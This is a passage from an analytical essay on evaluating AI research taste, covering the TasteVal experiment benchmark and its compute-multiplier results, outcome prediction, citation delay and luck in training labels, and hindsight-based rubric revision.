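TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, uses no rater. It has eight tasks in AI development, such as choosing data for training a language model. The tested model designs an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to plan the next experiment. The cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor. A program then scores the final product on data that the model has not seen, so a persuasive plan does not raise the score by itself.

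Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task became the standard. The main measure is how much computing the tested model saved:

`compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed to reach the same score`

If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. When two runs end at different scores, the comparison uses the lower final score. Claude Opus 5.5's average multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert.

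This is good evidence that AI can outperform experts at designing and interpreting experiments when it has quick, reliable feedback, but weaker evidence of insight. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the tested models' final submissions for new ideas, and it found no component that was absent from earlier work. It also found none in the human experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods. Some models also had poor experimental habits. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, whereas the strongest experts measured this first.

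TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, which Sherburn and Jaffe describe as a significant part of research taste. Its tasks are also deliberately easy to score. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. In TASTE, models had to judge safety proposals without feedback, and even leading ones did little better than chance. So a model can be good at improving an idea through experiments without being able to predict which idea is better.

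Another test in the same study comes closer to measuring that foresight. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results from the same project. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Predicting what happens when something changes is close to what Hitchcock and Woodward mean by explanation. But a model may also predict well by drawing on many similar experiments, without understanding why they worked.

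### Delay, luck and questions without results

Developers who want to train on later results have to wait for them. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but they can only count citations up to the present. If researchers ignore a deep paper for twenty years and then build on it, a reward model trained in the meantime will learn to prefer a more cited paper over it.

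Luck also affects which ideas succeed. Suppose idea A works in 30% of attempts and idea B in 15%, and a team tries each once. In 64% of cases, both ideas work or both fail, so the result doesn't favour either. When only one works, it is B 29% of the time, so labelling the successful idea as better would be wrong in those cases.

Luck averages out over many pairs, but a bias toward fashionable topics does not. So luck is a serious problem with 43 completed projects, while fashion is the greater concern with 720,341 pairs of papers. Neither source has labels for ideas that nobody tried.

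Later evidence can also help a judge of depth without replacing it. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) applies this idea to proposals in quantum research. One language model scores each proposal on six criteria, including depth, using only information available when the proposal was written. A second model is given the later outcomes, looks for the causes of the first model's errors and revises the rubric that model uses. If the second model finds that a high novelty score rested on unsupported claims, for example, the new rubric can require stronger evidence. The researchers keep a revision only if it reduces errors on other proposals and reveals nothing about their outcomes.

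The target scores come from another rubric, so this method still needs a judge that can recognise depth in hindsight. Fan and colleagues also found that researchers sometimes preferred different proposals from the same pair. Later results may show whether a method worked, but not how much weight to give generality or simplicity.

Explanations of familiar things don't lead to experiments or citations, but they can affect what readers are able to do. People could read one of the two mirror answers and then be asked to predict what they would see in a mirror on the floor. Researchers similarly tested what students had learned after the Dr. Fox lectures. If readers of Answer B predicted better, that would be a later result in its favour. Someone would still have to write questions that test understanding and can't be answered by repeating the text.

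Even this check is unavailable when nobody knows the right answer. No experiment will settle whether an "ought" follows from an "is", and philosophers often cite an argument to reject it. A forecast about a distant risk may not be testable until long after developers need the label. If people act on the warning and the disaster never happens, it may be unclear whether the forecast was wrong or their response prevented the disaster.
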